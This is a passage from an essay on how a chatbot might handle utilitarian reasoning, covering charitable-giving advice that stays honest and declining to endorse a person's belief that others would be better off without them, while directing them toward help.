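Utilitarians have their own reason to recommend less than the theory requires. Suppose one person in a hundred would follow advice to give $36,000 a year, and one in ten would follow advice to give $6,000. The first recommendation would raise an average of $360 per person advised, and the second $600, so a chatbot trying to save the most lives would recommend the smaller gift. Telling people that nothing more is required would be dishonest if the theory requires more, but the chatbot can be honest without discouraging people from giving. It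 can explain what act utilitarianism implies, why many philosophers reject it, and how much good a gift that Ruth could keep up would do. That would help her more than a verdict, because the larger sacrifice is required only if the utilitarian premises are true, and a chatbot can't settle that for her.

None of this applies when someone tells a chatbot that other people would be better off without them. Someone who says this is usually in despair, and the belief is almost certainly false. The chatbot hears only that person's account, can't check it, and may be talking to many others in the same position. Mistakenly agreeing even once could lead to a death, and no calculation the chatbot made during the conversation would be reliable enough to justify that risk. So even on utilitarian grounds, a chatbot should never agree with such reasoning. It should take the person's distress seriously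 and help them reach other people, including emergency services if they are in danger.

A chatbot can still give a direct answer about the argument when a student asks whether Godwin's chambermaid ought to have died. If the student starts asking about themselves instead, the chatbot should set the argument aside and attend to the student.
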